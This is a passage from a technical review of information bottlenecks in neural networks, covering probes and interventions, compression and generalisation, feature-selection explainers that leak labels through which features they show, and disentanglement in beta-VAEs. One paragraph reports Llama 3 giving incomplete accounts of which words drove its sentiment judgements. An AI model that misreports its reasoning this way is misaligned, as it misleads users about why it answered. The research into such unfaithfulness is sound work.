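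The result also applies only to prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many operations in transformers cannot be undone for arbitrary numbers, and that transformers are invertible only on the inputs they actually receive.

If "discard" in the first premise means that the information is no longer in Z, these results show that ordinary training does not guarantee discarding, and that it hardly happens in language models for prompts of moderate length. They don't show that a later layer or a person could easily read the information. For example, a model might store the difference between "big" and "large" at the start of a long prompt in tiny changes to thousands of numbers.

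### Whether irrelevant features stay readable

It is more practical to ask whether a simple probe can still find features that the task does not need. A layer's total information about the input may not show this, as Saxe and colleagues found with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. They calculated the information as though the layer contained some noise, so that the values would be finite. During training, the layer's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then declined, while its information about the relevant ones grew. Its total information did not fall, so the network suppressed the irrelevant inputs without a separate compression phase.

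Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the same thing in image classifiers. They made pictures of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained each network to recognise one of these features, then trained linear probes to read all three from its upper layers. They also probed networks with random weights to measure how much could be read before any learning.

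A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. In a second set of pictures, which showed large letters made of small ones, a probe could identify either letter from that layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Training made the target feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable, and made the other features harder to read. The probes still identified those other features more often than chance, so training had only partly suppressed them. In AlexNet they became harder to read from layer to layer, but this also happened in the untrained network, so depth alone caused some of the loss.

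Training could also suppress features that predicted the label. When shape and colour both determined the label, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode in some layers than it had been before training. Either feature was enough to predict the label, so the network was discarding redundant information. But people who care about shape would think it discarded the wrong feature.

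How much survives depends on the feature. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained kept almost no information about random JPEG settings, but orientation lasts much better. *IRIS* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the angle of a striped pattern with a score above 95% in every tested layer of several vision transformers, including layers where orientation no longer had much influence on which pictures had similar representations. Orientation may well be useful for the tasks these networks learned, so the finding is better evidence about how features fade than about whether networks discard irrelevant ones.

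*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) divides a representation into directions that carry a picture's content, directions that carry its category, and a remainder. The paper did not use the picture's style to choose these directions, and style was easiest to retrieve from the remainder. Someone who examined only the content and category directions would have missed much of the information about style.

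Ordinary training does not push a network to remove nuisance information that does no harm. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that labelling the units with concepts does not do so either.

A network may lose information because of its architecture rather than its training. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear formula to reconstruct each small patch of the layer's input from the layer's output.

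Among layers whose patches covered more than one position, the formula explained nearly all the variance in the first layer but only 10% to 40% in the last in seven of the nine networks. In the other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, it still explained 66% and 79% in the last layer. The share explained depended strongly on how many directions of variation the layer had to fit into each output value. Layers with at least as many outputs as directions lost almost nothing, however deep they were.

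Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced each layer's weights with random ones. The effect varied between architectures, so training did not generally discard more than random weights did. The layers' width did not cause all of the loss, because weights trained specifically to preserve the patch did better in nearly every layer. The scores also understate what the layers keep, since more complicated formulas recovered more.

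### The difference between readable and used

A probe may detect colour in a network that classifies shapes even if colour did not affect the classification. The researchers trained the probe themselves, and it can use parts of Z that the rest of the network does not use.

In the simplest case, Z has two units. One records whether a picture shows a circle or a square, and the other records whether the background is green or yellow. The predictor uses only the first unit. A probe can read the background perfectly, but changing the second unit from green to yellow does not change the prediction.

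That change is an intervention, and the same procedure works on real networks:

1. Find the part of Z that seems to carry the feature.
2. Replace its value with the value from an input where the feature is different, and leave the rest of Z alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the prediction with the original one.
4. Make edits of a similar size elsewhere in Z, to check that the effect isn't just damage.

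Switching off random units did not improve the profession classifier, so the gain from switching off the chosen ones was not just a side effect of damaging the network.

The i-RevNet is an unusually clear case of a network keeping readable information that it does not use. Its last layer keeps the whole photograph as a grid of values for different positions, but the classifier uses only the averages over those positions. Swapping the values at two positions would change the picture that the inverse network produces but not the prediction. Much of the information in the averages also makes little difference to accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues tested simple classifiers on 100 of the classes and found that accuracy dropped significantly only when they kept fewer than about 200 directions of the averaged layer.

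Interventions can mislead too. An edit may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, or also change a feature that overlaps with the intended one. A network may also hold several copies of the same information, so that removing one has no effect. An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged therefore shows only that the prediction did not depend on that part of Z for those inputs.

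Probes can also miss information that a network uses, as a linear probe partly did when one number stored two features. More powerful probes would solve this, but they could succeed by doing the computation themselves. If every prompt has its own internal state, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the prompt from that state and then calculate anything about it. Its success would show nothing about what the model represents in a convenient form.

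Applying a simple probe to both the trained network and one with random weights shows whether training has made a feature easier to read, but only an intervention can show whether the prediction depends on that feature.

### What remains of the case for compression

The counterexamples show that networks can do well without compression, but compression might still help when it occurs. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026), Kawaguchi and colleagues provided the first rigorous guarantee of this kind in 2023, a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data.

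The original theory needed a correction because it treated the encoder as fixed in advance. Imagine an encoder that memorises the label of every training photograph and outputs just that label. Its representation is as compressed as possible, yet it is useless for new photographs. The memorised labels are in the encoder's weights, where I(X;Z) does not count them. Yang, Shi and colleagues make the missing term explicit:

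I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z|E) + I(X;E)

Here X and Z stand for all the training inputs and their representations, and E is the trained encoder. The first term on the right is the information in Z when the encoder is held fixed. The second is the information that the encoder itself contains about X. Kawaguchi and colleagues added a closely related term to their guarantee, so a network benefits from the guarantee only if it compresses in both senses.

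If both terms are small, the guarantee implies that the network should do about as well on new data as on old. It implies little about performance when the terms are large, so the success of the i-RevNet does not contradict it.

Yang, Shi and colleagues propose a measure that avoids estimating I(X;Z). Suppose two people have the same photographs and the same untrained network, but only one of them has the labels. She sends the labels to the other in batches. Before each new batch, both train the network on the labels sent so far. The better the network predicts the next batch, the fewer bits she needs to send it. The measure is the total number of bits she sends minus the number she would have needed if both had started with the fully trained network. It roughly measures how much the network had to learn from the data.

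On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This is good evidence that some kind of compression goes with generalisation. But the compression is in the description of the trained weights, and those weights could still pass all the information in a photograph from layer to layer.

The first premise is more plausible if "discard" means "make hard to extract". Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the last layer of the i-RevNet responds to small changes in a typical photograph. Of about 150,000 possible directions of change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total response and 10,000 for 97%. The network shrinks most other differences between photographs so much that a little noise would hide them. It does not strictly discard them, since its exact inverse recovers them.

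Clustering in Z, fading features and falling binned information all fit this description. The 2017 experiment did detect such a change, and its 30 bins set a fixed limit on how finely the layer could be read. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) still describes language model training as lossy compression, which is compatible with the proof that these models are injective if the loss is in what can be read at limited precision.

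A person reading Z also has limited precision, so an ordinary network can make much of the task-irrelevant information unreadable to her without removing any of it. The effect varies by feature. Random JPEG settings were almost unreadable after training, whereas colour and texture were still readable in networks that had learned only to recognise shapes.

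## Models that select a few input features

With a mask, Z consists of some of the original words or pixels, so a person can read it directly, apparently without probes or interventions. If the second premise holds for any bottleneck model, it should hold here. It could fail mainly because the choice of which inputs to show also carries information.

### Passages from beer reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, designed a model that backs each prediction with a short passage from the text, called a rationale. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives every word a probability of being kept. It then makes a random keep-or-drop decision for each word, using those probabilities. A second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words and estimates the target. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of

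squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The second term keeps the passage short. The third counts the places where a kept word sits next to a dropped one, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Each word is either kept or dropped, so training can't adjust the selection by small amounts. Lei and colleagues instead sampled selections and made the ones with lower loss more likely.

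The researchers tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. The model learned to predict one of these ratings without labels showing which sentences were about that aspect. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked the relevant sentences, and the researchers measured what share of the words the model kept came from those sentences.

| Aspect | Text kept | Selector and predictor | Attention weights | Word-pair classifier |
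|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 96.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 21.6% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% | 24.9% |

The attention model was the main alternative at the time. It uses every word and gives each one a weight, which people often treat as a measure of the word's importance.

### Choosing k inputs

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, a method for explaining existing models. For each input, a selector picks a set S of k features, whose values are written X_S. The selector is trained to maximise I(X_S;Y), the mutual information between those values and the existing model's output Y.

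As in the variational bottleneck, a second network provides a lower bound on this quantity. It is trained jointly with the selector to predict Y from the chosen features, with the others set to zero.

Chen and colleagues limited the selector to ten words per film review, from reviews that averaged 231 words. The original classifier gave the same answer for those ten words as for the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more often than people who had read the full reviews (83.3%). For images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the original classifier gave the same answer for four of the 49 patches as for the full image 95.8% of the time.

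A fixed k doesn't work well if some predictions depend on two features and others on five. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary from one input to the next. Training penalizes the selector for each feature it keeps, and a third network, the baseline, helps train the selector.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, later ran INVASE and L2X on artificial data with 11 features, where they knew which ones determined the label. In the three datasets where the relevant features changed from case to case, INVASE found 83–90% of them, and 1–9% of its choices were wrong. L2X found 44–53%, and about half or more of its choices were wrong, partly because it had to pick five features even when only three mattered.

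### Adding noise inside a finished network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, left the network as it was and added noise to one of its middle layers. If R is an activation in that layer, the later layers receive

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. For each picture, the method looks for the values of λ that minimise

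classification error + β × information passed

To measure the information, the method compares the distribution of Z for this picture with that of pure noise, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose R lies r standard deviations from its average. Both distributions are bell curves, so the cost in bits is

[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] / (2 ln 2)

For r = 1, this gives 0 bits at λ = 0, about 0.6 bits at λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. Adding up the bits at each position produces a map of the picture. In one photograph of monkeys, their faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none.

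Schulz and colleagues compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the main object in 11,849 ImageNet photographs. For a box covering n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the share was 62.0%, compared with 46.8% for the best older method and 16.7% for random scores. This is good evidence that the maps find objects, but weaker evidence that they explain predictions, because an accurate map of a network that recognised boats by the water around them ought to score badly on this test.

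A second test deleted parts of each picture in order of their scores and measured the network's confidence. The method's lead was small in this test, and one older method scored slightly higher in one of the four comparisons. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adapted the method to language models, where it scores each token.

The number of bits assigned to a region is an upper bound on its information, so the network can do without a region assigned zero bits. But Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use that region without the added noise. After the adjustment, the network also usually gave the correct class a probability close to 1. They took this as a sign that the noise had removed only evidence against that class. A map like this shows the evidence for an answer but may omit evidence against it.

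### Cats on the left, dogs on the right

Suppose a selector may show one pixel of each photograph, and the task is to distinguish cats from dogs. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe how it can get a perfect score with pixels that have nothing to do with the animal:

1. The selector reads the whole photograph and works out which animal it shows.
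2. It shows a pixel on the left for a cat and a pixel on the right for a dog.
3. The predictor learns that left means cat and right means dog.

Both selected pixels might be plain background. Their colours would then be useless for recognising the animal, but their positions would still identify it. Z consists of the selected values and the choice of which values to select, and here the choice holds all the information about the label.

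The objective rewards this trick because training penalises the number of features shown, but not the information carried by which features are chosen. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The resulting code is a copy of the label, like the optimal code that Kolchinsky and colleagues found, but expressed as a pixel's position.

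*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a selector and predictor that train together with a penalty on each feature shown. It proves that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector never shows more than one feature.

They also saw this happen when they trained L2X to select one pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor was 96.0% accurate. To measure how well the selected pixels predict the digit when the choice of pixels reveals nothing about it, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on pictures with randomly chosen pixels hidden. A random choice is unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X can learn only from the pixel values.

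| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, showing one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so the pixels L2X selected provided almost no evidence about the digit. Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X to fix this. It trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, so encoding the digit in the positions of the selected pixels doesn't help the selector, which has to find informative pixels instead.

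The same problem appeared in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% accurate under EVAL-X, where guessing would be about 50% accurate. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three were between 2.29 and 3.57.

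A text selector could also encode the label in its choice of snippet, for example by showing the predictor a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. This weakens the guarantee that Jain and colleagues called "faithful by construction", because any word in the text may have influenced which snippet their predictor received.

### Features that decide which other features matter

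In a more realistic version of the problem, the selected features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An image of the heart is informative when troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to show the predictor, without showing the result itself. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it received, but a doctor who reads the explanation would not learn that the blood test affected the prediction.

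Puli and colleagues use a small example that makes the effect easy to calculate. Three features, a, b and c, are independent fair coin tosses. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. The table compares how often someone could guess the label from the displayed values alone and from those values plus the selector's choice.

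| What the selector shows | Values alone | Values and choice |
|---|---|---|
| A background pixel whose position stands for the animal | 50% | 100% |
| Either a or b, depending on c | 70% | 90% |
| c, together with whichever of a and b it points to | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, a matches the label 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0, for an average of 70%. The selector's choice reveals c, which raises this to 90%. The displayed value alone carries 0.12 bits of information about the label, while the value and the choice together carry 0.53 bits. The third row has no gap because anyone who can see c already knows what the selector will choose.

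Puli and colleagues used this gap to define an encoding explanation, one in which the selector's choice of features helps predict the label even for someone who already knows those features' values. In a non-encoding explanation, all the explanation's information about the label is in the displayed values. The definition covers the corner pixel and the missing troponin result. It also covers a subtler case, in which a selector is given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" and shows only "terrible". That word leads to the right prediction because it usually signals a bad review, but here it describes the day.

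Almost all the features INVASE missed on the artificial data were of this kind. In each of the three datasets, one feature determined which of the others mattered, so a correct explanation always had to include it. INVASE included it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues calculated that if INVASE had always included it, its detection rate would have risen from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

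### Tests and remedies

A common way to test an explanation is to hide the features it selected, train a new model on the rest, and measure the drop in accuracy. Puli and colleagues proved that two versions of this test, ROAR and FRESH, can give an encoding explanation the highest possible score. In the coin example, hiding whichever of a and b matters leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the explanation seems complete although it never showed c. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related flaw in which a new model trained on altered inputs can learn the code from the locations of the missing features.

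EVAL-X is better because an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding, as Puli and colleagues proved. But if explanations must be short, they may be unable to reach that score, and EVAL-X can then score an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one.

They showed this with pictures that each contained two animals and a coloured area. The colour determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal. EVAL-X scores are average log-probabilities, so higher is better, and guessing gives −0.69. Their own test, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice of features adds to the displayed values.

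| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X ranks both encoding explanations below the one that always shows the lower animal. That explanation uses the same patch every time, so the choice of patch carries no hidden information. Some readers might still disagree with the order, because the patch shows the relevant animal only when the colour points to the lower one.

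REAL-X failed the new test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it showed the animal that the colour indicated and omitted the colour in every picture. Training on random selections had removed the corner-pixel code, but a one-patch explanation could not include both relevant features.

People can also design explanations to get past EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this by choosing words that usually occur with whichever label the explanation was meant to signal. On a dataset of film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them as a code. This is the "terrible" trick on a larger scale. The words do predict the label in general, so a test that uses only their values does not flag them.

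Language models that explain themselves can do the same thing without being trained to select input features. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the second sentence, even though changing that sentence changed which adjective it listed.

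L2X and INVASE replace each hidden feature with a zero, which the predictor can learn to treat as a signal. *Hide&Seek*, by Ellinson and colleagues, instead replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data, so the predictor can't easily distinguish them from real values. On artificial data, its selector found the deciding feature in essentially every case. The method took 5 seconds to run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE. The selector was less accurate on real credit records, whose features are highly correlated. On the three credit tasks with a deciding feature, 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

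Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage becomes impossible if the random values follow the right distribution given the features that remain visible. This hides which values are real, but the selector can still leak information through its choice of when to show a feature. Suppose every photograph of a dog or cat has a coin in the corner that is unrelated to the animal. The selector leaves the coin visible if it shows heads next to a dog or tails next to a cat, and otherwise replaces it with a random toss. Half the time, the predictor sees a real coin that matches the animal. The rest of the time it sees a random coin, which matches in half the cases, so the coin predicts the animal 75% of the time. Training is unlikely to produce this behaviour if one feature is enough to identify the animal, but it might if many features are needed and each one carries a penalty.

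The noise method is safer in this respect because the noise is added after the network has finished training, so the network can't learn a code. But the network also hasn't learned to handle partly noisy activations, so its outputs for them may not reflect how it processes normal pictures.

### Bad habits and spare evidence

Training can also get stuck on a poor selection even when the selector passes no code to the predictor. Suppose that early in training the selector picks the opening sentence of each review, which is slightly informative. The predictor learns to use only opening sentences. If the selector then picks a much more informative sentence from the middle, the predictor makes more errors because it has not learned to use such sentences, so training pushes the selector back to the opening.

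This trap isn't inevitable. The selectors that Lei and colleagues trained started with low precision and improved after a few passes through the data. Ellinson and colleagues found that a heavy penalty on the number of features early in training makes a poor outcome more likely, so they start the penalty near zero and increase it with the square of the training time. *FR* (2022) has the selector and predictor share the component that turns words into vectors, so that what one learns about the text is available to the other. REAL-X also helps, because its predictor trains on random selections, which include every kind of sentence. But that predictor has a harder task, because the number of possible selections doubles with each additional feature.

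Even when a selector works as intended, there may be no single correct selection. A review might call a film "wonderful" in its first and last sentences, and either occurrence would be enough to show that the review is positive. The proof by Chen and colleagues allows an optimal selector to choose any of several equally informative sets of features. Schulz and colleagues note that their method may discard some of the evidence when a photograph contains several objects of the same kind, and that its maps can vary slightly from run to run.

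If a review says "wonderful" twice and the selector shows only the first, a reader might conclude that deleting that word would change the prediction, but it probably wouldn't. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists two standard requirements that address this. A rationale should be sufficient, meaning that it supports the right label on its own, and comprehensive, meaning that nobody can infer the label from the words left out. The second requirement would require the selector to show both copies of "wonderful". It also conflicts with keeping the rationale short, since a long review may express the same opinion in many ways.

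### Doubts about mutual information

A model trained to select text that predicts a rating may select text about a different aspect if the ratings are correlated. In the beer reviews, people who liked how a beer looked usually liked how it smelled, and the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. Sentences about smell therefore helped to predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so they trained it on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They left out taste because it still had a correlation above 50% with the overall rating. The model reached 96.3% precision for appearance after training on this selected data, and few users would know which correlations to remove from their own data.

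Most later work on rationales trains the selector to maximise the mutual information between the selected text and the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) argues that this makes the search harder than necessary, because spurious features also score highly. It proposes measuring how the prediction changes when the selected text is removed. Removing a spurious feature, like removing noise, should not change the prediction if the real reason for the label is still in the text.

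Suppose the shape in a picture determines a yes-or-no label exactly, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the picture frame is random. The two criteria then give these scores, in bits:

| Selected feature | Information about the label | Information lost by deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0.286 |
| Background | 0.714 | 0 |
| Frame | 0 | 0 |

Both criteria rank the shape first, but a selector that picks the background scores 71% of the maximum under the first criterion and zero under the second. In tests on six datasets, the deletion criterion improved overlap with passages people had marked by up to 10.4% over several recent variants of the mutual information approach.

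The advantage depends on the real reason being complete. In the earlier example, the shape agreed with the label only 90% of the time and the background 95%. Deleting the shape loses 0.115 bits and deleting the background loses 0.298, so the deletion criterion would choose the background. Beer ratings are probably closer to this case, because when a remark about a beer's appearance is vague, its smell can still improve the guess.

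Two papers take the criticism further. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) proposes replacing the mutual information criterion with an examination of which parts of the input a network uses. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise even in clean datasets. It treats a text as a real rationale plus trivial patterns, such as commas, that are independent of the label. If the selector shows commas only from favourable reviews, a comma perfectly predicts a favourable label. Collecting better data would not help in that case, because the selector created the correlation.

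The selector may also have maximised something other than the mutual information. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only if the second network's outputs equal the true probabilities of the label given the selected values. If that network has learned a code from the selector, its outputs do not equal these probabilities.

### What a sound selection establishes

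If a selection passes these tests, the choice of features adds no information beyond their values, and a reader knows that the displayed inputs are enough to support this prediction. This can expose a shortcut, such as the metal token in the pneumonia scans. Puli and colleagues mention that explanations of this type have helped show that COVID-19 detectors can rely on signals unrelated to the patient's physiology.

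The reader also needs to know which model can make its prediction from the selected inputs alone. In the design by Lei and colleagues, the predictor that reads the selected passage is the model being explained. L2X trains a second network to imitate the original one, so its selections might be enough for the imitation but not for the original. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the ten selected words to the original classifier. But that classifier was trained on whole reviews, so its response to ten words surrounded by zeros may not be typical of how it classifies a full review.

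A selection of input features doesn't show how the model combined them. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly names the freestyle skier Eileen Gu when asked who won the halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A selection might highlight "ski halfpipe" and "3 years after her debut in 2021". Those words are relevant, but they don't show whether the model added three to 2021, looked up the winner for 2024 and checked when she first competed, or just associated her name with the event.

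The selected region also doesn't show which of its properties mattered. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest and looking at its outline. Jethani and colleagues reported that REAL-X selected regions around the edges of the heart, which is where a radiologist would look. A model would need those regions whether it compared the two widths, responded to the brightness of the heart's border, or responded to a pattern in the pixels that no radiologist can see. The highlighted region would look the same in all three cases, so the radiologist would have to guess which concept the model had used.

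## Why equal information can sit in different coordinates

If a bottleneck had one unit per concept, the radiologist would not have to guess. She could check whether the prediction depended on the unit for the heart's width or the unit for the brightness of its border. The third premise is that a bottleneck separates the information it keeps into concepts in this way. Mutual information does not guarantee this, because it depends only on what Z reveals as a whole, and a network can divide the same information among its units in many ways.

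### Two codes for the same objects

Let Z′ = g(Z), where g is any invertible function, so that anyone who has Z′ can work out Z. Z′ depends on the input only through Z, so by the data processing inequality

I(Z′;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

Z is also a function of Z′, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two sides are equal. The same argument with X in place of Y gives I(X;Z′) = I(X;Z). So Z and Z′ have the same score, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), at every β.

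Suppose the inputs are four equally common objects that people describe with two concepts, red (C₁) and round (C₂). A plain code stores C₁ and C₂. An XOR code stores C₁ and "C₁ XOR C₂", which is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts applies.

| Object | Red (C₁) | Round (C₂) | C₁ XOR C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red brick | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

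Both codes have two units and carry 2 bits. The XOR unit groups red bricks with green balls, a category with no everyday name, and on its own it carries no information about colour or shape. But someone who had grown up with the XOR code would find "round" the contrived category, because C₂ equals C₁ XOR (C₁ XOR C₂).

Both codes have a unit that stands for red, but switching it off has different effects. In the plain code a red ball becomes a green ball, while in the XOR code, with the other unit held fixed, it becomes a green brick. If the prediction changed after the XOR edit, that would not establish that colour mattered, because the edit also changed the shape.

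Limiting the predictor can make one code more useful than another that carries the same information. Suppose the predictor can only add up weighted units and compare the total with a threshold. It can identify round objects perfectly from the plain code but not from the XOR code. If the target is whether exactly one concept applies, only the XOR code works. If the target is "red ball", both work. Limiting the predictor therefore favours units that suit the target, whether or not people have words for them.

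### Noise in each unit

The β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder, is the best-known attempt to get one unit per factor without labels. A factor is a property that varies across the data, such as an object's size. The model uses the same kind of noisy code and penalty as the bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues, but it reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label. Training maximises the average of

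log p(x|z) − β KL[q(z|x) || p(z)]

where q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for one input and p(z) is a fixed bell curve in which the units are independent. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger β. Researchers call the result disentangled if each unit follows a single factor.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, interpret the β-VAE as an information bottleneck whose target is the input itself, with each unit acting as a separate noisy channel. They trained models on pictures of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four units, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

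It is less obvious why the units should line up with the factors, because the bell curve p(z) looks the same however one rotates its axes. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) calls the alignment a mystery for this reason. The alignment appears to come from the noise. Engineers usually give each unit independent noise to reduce computation, but this also makes some axes better than others.

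For example, suppose a linear model encodes pictures that have two independent features, one of which affects the pixels more strongly than the other. Let s² be the strength of a unit's effect on the reconstruction, relative to the assumed pixel noise. At β = 1, the best noise variance for that unit is 1/(1 + s²), and encoding it this precisely takes ½ log₂(1 + s²) bits. The table compares a code that gives each feature its own unit with one that rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that both units mix the two features.

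| | One feature per unit | Both features in each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the units, s² | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Best noise variance | 1/10 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Total cost in bits | 2.16 | 2.58 |

The rest of the loss is the same for both codes, so mixing the features adds 0.42 bits per picture. The mixed units are too noisy for the strong feature and more precise than necessary for the weak one. If the two features were equally strong, rotating the axes would not change the loss.

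Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, tested this by training linear models with two kinds of noise. Both fitted the data. When each unit had its own noise, the units lined up with the independent components of the data, though training took longer. When the noise could be correlated between units, they pointed in arbitrary directions. Allen then trained nonlinear models on dSprites, a dataset of images of simple white shapes with five known factors. Disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was separate, but showed no clear trend when it could be correlated. This is good evidence that the form of the noise matters and that compression alone is not enough for disentanglement.

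But the axes that result from the noise need not match human concepts. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that separate noise pushes the model towards directions much like principal components. For the data on height and arm span, those are overall size and the difference between the two measurements. The units of a linear β-VAE would therefore encode these combinations rather than height and arm span, the properties people measure.

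The reconstruction error also affects which factors the model keeps. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of the dSprites pictures and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 4.5 bits it conveyed only the shape's position. By 10.5 bits it also conveyed size, by 22 bits the kind of shape, and by 34 bits rotation. Position came first because the pixel-by-pixel error is large when a shape is a few pixels out of place.

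### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data in general. Suppose two or more independent, continuous factors generate the pictures. The theorem states that there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors that have the same distribution and generate the same pictures, but in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. They construct these sets as follows:

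1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Stretch each percentile so that it follows a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the axes so that every new value mixes all the old ones. Independent standard bell curves remain independent standard bell curves after a rotation.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which gives the new values the original distributions.

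If the factors are size and brightness, an equivalent pair might be roughly "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness". Varying either pair can produce the same pictures, equally often. A method that receives only the pictures therefore cannot determine which pair is the real one, even with unlimited data. If its units match one pair, each unit combines both factors of the other.

Requiring the units to be independent therefore doesn't solve the problem. But the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have helpful structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally learn the true factors, but concludes that this requires suitable assumptions about both the method and the data.

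Allen gives one set of assumptions sufficient for a model's units to match the true factors, except for their order and sign. In both the true process and the trained model, each factor must change the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes the others make, and the strength of its effect must not depend on the other factors. The model must also reproduce the data distribution, and no two factors can be interchangeable in a certain technical sense. The theorem's rotation breaks the right-angle condition, so the two results are compatible.

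The conditions are demanding, though. Moving a large object changes more pixels than moving a small one, so size and position break the second condition in ordinary pictures. Separate noise encourages the conditions only on average, which Allen suggests may be why β-VAEs disentangle inconsistently. He also cites work showing that disentanglement can be sensitive to changes in the data.

### More than 12,000 models

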